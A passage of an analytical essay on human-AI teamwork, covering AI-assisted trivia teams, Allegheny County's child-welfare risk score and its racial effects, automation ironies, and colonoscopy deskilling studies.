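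In the other part of the game, teams agreed on an answer, saw both AI teammates' answers with confidence levels and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

| Source of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its two AI teammates, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI answer on every question | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

This is strong synergy. The teams did better even than someone who always knew which of the two AI answers to choose. They gave up a correct first answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of opportunities, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%. These rates are approximate because the counts behind them add up to more than the 1,440 decisions the study reports.

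About half of the missed opportunities came from 31 cases in which one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other AI had the right one. Teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of these cases (64.5%), which Gor and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. But the published counts imply that when only one AI agreed with the team, the team was right at least 183 times, while the other AI was right in these 31 cases. Siding with the majority was therefore sensible, and by a rational benchmark, not every resulting error is a bias.

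The AIs' confidence scores were a poor guide to which AI to believe. The trivia teams rarely relied on them, and when they did, they were right only about half the time. In the DeepMind study, the same model produced every confidence score with the same calculation. The trivia teams had to compare scores from systems built by different people, so an answer scored 93% by one system was not necessarily more likely to be right than an answer scored 87% by another.

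The synergy came partly from the questions, which the writers designed so that people and AI would have different weaknesses. The players were also skilled and motivated, and they could discuss each answer with teammates.

Practice affected these teams differently from the fact-checkers in the DeepMind study. When their AI teammates disagreed, teams chose the correct answer 27% of the time early on and 75% later. The teams could see which AI teammates got questions right, whereas the fact-checkers mainly seem to have become better at checking facts themselves. The topics changed from round to round, though, so some of the teams' improvement may have come from easier choices.

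## Two real deployments: child-welfare screening and colonoscopy

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect the county should investigate. Unlike the trivia players, who could see whether their AI teammates answered correctly, the screeners rarely get feedback on whether the score was right. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that when the county introduced the score in 2016, screeners did not find out what happened to the families afterwards. But they do know what the caller said, which is information the model lacks.

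### Who gets a visit

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million people and receives 15,000 calls about concerns for children each year. The county DHS's *Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (2025) notes that many are about a family's needs, such as housing, rather than abuse. State law requires an investigation when the allegation is abuse. For the other reports, which mostly allege neglect, a screener recommends whether to send an investigator, and a supervisor decides.

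The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool used two models trained on past reports. One estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated how likely someone was to report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. Both used public records about the family, including earlier welfare cases, criminal history, mental-health treatment and public benefits. The tool converted the estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the report. A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, though a supervisor could still overrule this.

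Screeners can look up the records behind the score if they have time. They also know what the caller saw, how recently, and how worried the caller sounded. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes screeners making a recommendation before they run the tool. This resembles the cognitive forcing design in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice.

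### When the tool displayed the wrong score

For more than a year after the launch, some scores were wrong because certain database queries returned zero when they shouldn't have. As a result, the tool could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the scores and compared reports that had the same displayed score but different correct ones. If screeners had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated the same share of these reports whatever the correct score was.

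Screeners and supervisors did not rely on the displayed score alone. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all reports the tool flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

The screeners did better than the nurses did with misleading predictions, but the county still investigated more than half of the falsely flagged reports. Some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners could see the correct records even when the tool had misread them. The screeners had also learned to do the job without a score.

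Screeners could have produced this result without noticing the errors. They could have ignored the score and relied on the call and the records, which are also the basis for the correct score. The researchers reply that decisions did change after the county introduced the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after, but among reports that deserved a mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

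However, the displayed score may not have caused that rise. Screeners investigated about the same share of these reports whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If the display had caused the rise, they should have investigated a smaller share when the score was too low. Perhaps screeners had learned from the tool which records to look for, or supervisors had become more cautious. The fault also wasn't random, since it affected only families with certain kinds of records, who may have differed in other ways.

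### Whether an override was right

De-Arteaga and colleagues checked whether the screeners were right to depart from the score by looking at what investigators did next. Among investigated reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those that should have scored higher, and for 15% of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so they could not have been following it. But this check covers only the families they visited, so it can't identify children whom the screeners wrongly left alone.

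Another option is to test each decision against the outcomes that the model predicts. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. They warn that this is a poor measure, for two reasons.

The decision to investigate affects the outcome used to judge it, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same child under the other decision. Suppose an investigator visits a family and arranges help with food and childcare. The child stays at home and nobody reports the family again, so the investigation counts as a mistake, although it may have prevented a crisis. If the screener had left the family alone, the child would have been less likely to enter foster care, partly because no investigator would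 have visited.

The model estimates long-term risk, while a screener has to judge whether a child is in danger now and whether an investigation would help. Guerdan and colleagues argued that a similar mismatch exists between judges' decisions and re-arrest predictions. A high score may reflect old problems. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a GroupLens blog post about the study, describes one worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant to the family's present situation.

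The measured accuracies are weak evidence about whether the tool alone does better than workers using it. Cheng and colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for workers using it. After the county sent a corrected dataset, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculation in an *Extended Analysis* and got 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. The ranking reversed because the corrected dataset identified children differently and excluded different reports. A screener can also score well on this measure without investigating anyone. If only a quarter of reports were followed by either outcome, that screener would be 75% accurate.

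### What the caller adds

The hotel moderator and the AI read the same reviews, so the moderator could beat the AI only by reading them better. Screeners have private information (information the model cannot use), which gives them another way to achieve synergy.

Suppose 100 reports have the same high score, 40 of them involve a child in danger, and the county can visit 50 families. Using only the score, the county would have to choose at random and would reach about 20 of the 40 children. Now suppose that in 50 of the calls, the caller describes something happening at that moment, and 35 of the endangered children are in this group. A screener who sends investigators to those 50 families reaches 35 children. The screener overrides the other 50 high scores and is wrong about 5 of them, but still reaches about 15 more children than the county would using the score alone. A more accurate model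 trained on the same records would still lack the information from the calls.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the best evidence that this happens in practice. It reports a randomised trial in another American county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score much like Allegheny's, which estimated the risk of foster care on a scale from 1 to 20. They were free to ignore it.

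Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records, which avoids much of the problem with the model's own target because the agency doesn't decide whether a child arrives at a hospital with an injury. Injury-related admissions were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score. The overall rate of investigation did not change, so the teams must have made better choices about which families to visit.

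They did not do this by following the score, since investigations of children with high scores did not increase. Notes from the meetings suggest instead that the score drew the teams' attention to matters it did not cover, such as changes in a family's circumstances in light of its history. Grimon and Mills think it may have spared the teams some searching of old records, leaving more time for the current allegation. The teams may also have considered where a visit would help most. A family with a long record may have a high score, but another visit might add little to what the agency already does for them.

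The trial shows augmentation directly, because it compared teams that had the score with teams that did not. The evidence for synergy is less direct because, for legal and practical reasons, the trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have on its own. They also found that requiring workers to investigate every family above a certain score would probably not have helped.

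The design may not suit every agency. The teams discussed each case together, whereas in Allegheny a screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor then reviews it. The trial's benefits were also concentrated in complex reports, including those that workers said they were uncertain about.

### Black and white children

Private information can also bring prejudice into a decision, and American child-welfare agencies investigate Black families at much higher rates than white ones. Cheng and colleagues asked whether Allegheny's workers made this gap larger or smaller than the tool alone would have. They compared real decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy in which the tool made every decision and the county investigated every child with a score of 15 or more.

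The table uses the corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues. Its last row is calculated from their counts of children with mandatory flags.

| Children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory flags only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

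The workers' gap was less than half of the tool's. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a threshold of 15 would have had the county investigate about 59% of these children, while workers investigated about 47%. But investigating only the children with mandatory flags, about 27%, would also have produced a larger gap than the workers' decisions did. The difference in the number of investigations therefore doesn't explain the result.

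A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer. If children in one group are in danger more often, equal rates would leave some of them unprotected. Random decisions also shrink the gap. Someone who followed the tool in 40% of cases and tossed a coin in the rest would reduce the gap from 17.9 to about 7 points without correcting any bias.

In July 2021, the researchers observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors, who described weighing all the information about a family and adjusting for what they saw as the tool's limitations. This suggests that the workers were not acting at random. But by then, the decisions in the table were three years old and the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers had also shown participants figures on racial disparities before asking how they tried to be fair.

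In the table, the workers' own gap hardly changed, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 after. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger effect using reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and this difference fell by about 3 points afterwards. The difference in the rate of foster care placement within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Both changes were concentrated in the reports with the highest scores, where an investigation became the default.

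These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because people can make less unequal decisions than a tool would make alone and still make more equal decisions with the tool than without it. But the estimates from Rittenhouse and colleagues are valid only if nothing else around 2016 affected the treatment of Black and white families differently. Two of the three authors also helped to develop the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues report fewer errors for both groups, but they define an error by whether a child enters foster care, so their measure has the same problem as the model's target.

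Allegheny County DHS says the tool has been in use since 2016, and the county has revised it several times. The second version, introduced in November 2018, dropped public benefits as a predictor and added birth records. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the third, from July 2019, as the most recent. The studies of the fault and of the tool's decisions without people both concern the first version, so later versions could do better or worse in either respect. *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, an online list of press coverage, includes an Associated Press report that the US Justice Department had scrutinized the tool.

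### Skills from before the automation

De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether screeners hired after 2016 will be as good at resisting wrong scores as the screeners in their study, who had years of practice reading records without a score. New staff may never get that practice.

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) raised the same worry about factories and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*. Her argument about operators who must take over from a machine is roughly as follows.

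1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. They leave the operator to watch the system and to take over when it fails.
2. Skills and knowledge fade when people don't use them. A practised operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct.
3. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already. The situation calls for unusual actions, and so for more skill than normal work does.
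4. Automation therefore takes away the practice that operators need for the moments when they matter most.

The problem gets worse as the system becomes more reliable, because operators get almost no practice when it rarely fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had learned before automation, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

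Watching the system doesn't maintain these skills, and people are bad at watching anyway. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited her argument with case studies from three fields and found that the ironies remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable.

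### Polish endoscopists without their AI

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* seemed to show experienced doctors losing skill within months. The doctors were endoscopists, who perform colonoscopies by examining the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

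The AI in these studies analyses the live video and marks possible growths. Budzyń and colleagues looked back at records from four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The figures below come from *Augmentation or erosion?*

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
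|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists were experienced. If the AI caused the drop, then in about one in 17 patients examined without it, doctors missed an adenoma they would have found a few months earlier.

The study was not randomized, so the two groups of patients may have differed, for example in age. In a Norwegian study described below, each additional five years of age raised the odds of finding a larger growth by about 17%. If that figure also held for adenomas in Poland, a group of patients five years younger on average would have a detection rate of about 25% instead of 28.4%, which would account for about half of the drop. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors and still found lower odds of detection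 after the introduction of AI (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). The unadjusted odds ratio works out at 0.73, so the differences they adjusted for do not explain the drop, though differences they did not measure still could.

Workload is another possible explanation. The 648 examinations don't include those that the same centres did with AI in the same months. If the total number of examinations rose, the endoscopists may have found less because they were more rushed or tired. The season also changed, and a study with only three months on each side can't separate the effects of the season from those of the AI.

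The confidence interval may also be too narrow. It matches a simple calculation that treats every colonoscopy as independent, but 19 endoscopists did all of them. If a few of them got much worse and the others didn't change, the average is weaker evidence about endoscopists in general than you would expect from the number of patients.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, Bainbridge's argument doesn't explain it very well. The operators she described stopped controlling the process, while these endoscopists still did an average of 34 colonoscopies each without AI in three months, down from 42. That is regular practice, similar to the hands-on work in each shift that she recommended. Experienced doctors' skills would have to be very fragile for their detection rate to fall by a fifth despite this much practice.

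A change of habit seems more likely than a loss of ability. An endoscopist who expects the software to draw a box around a growth may search the screen less actively, and may keep doing so when the software is off. An earlier eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used AI. Such a habit could form in weeks and might also disappear quickly.

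### After the AI is switched off

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tracked 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the study measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it doesn't require a laboratory test.

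| Growth of 5 mm or more found | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced endoscopists while it was on. Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Among the experienced endoscopists, three got worse and three got better.

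Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may be temporary, because Budzyń and colleagues tested endoscopists who were still using AI for other patients. This fits the idea of a habit, but the Norwegian results could have other explanations. The AI made no clear difference to the experienced endoscopists even when it was on. Perhaps they paid it little attention and had no reason to change how they searched. The less experienced endoscopists were still learning, and their last phase came about 17 months after the first on average. The experience they gained in that time could have hidden a loss caused by the AI.

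The study can't exclude a fairly large loss either. The odds ratio for the experienced group was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. Some of the less experienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues (2026) that followed endoscopists for three years after AI was introduced. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, and those who had started with high rates improved. Over such a long period, ordinary learning could again have hidden some loss of skill. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, urges caution about the Polish finding but accepts that AI may be changing how endoscopists behave.

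None of these studies randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI. A trial that did so for several months, and then tested everyone without AI, would separate its effect from changes in patients, seasons and experience. To distinguish a habit of relying on AI from a lasting loss of skill, the trial would also need to test people while they were still using AI for other patients and again after they had stopped. So far, one study supports the prediction that skill fades and two found no decline, but the three did not measure the same thing.

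Skill loss would also distort the usual measure of augmentation. Suppose the Polish endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of patients when they used AI, the same rate as before it was introduced. Compared with their unassisted colonoscopies from the same months, AI would appear to raise detection by 6 percentage points. But patients examined with AI would be no better off than before, and those examined without it would be worse off.
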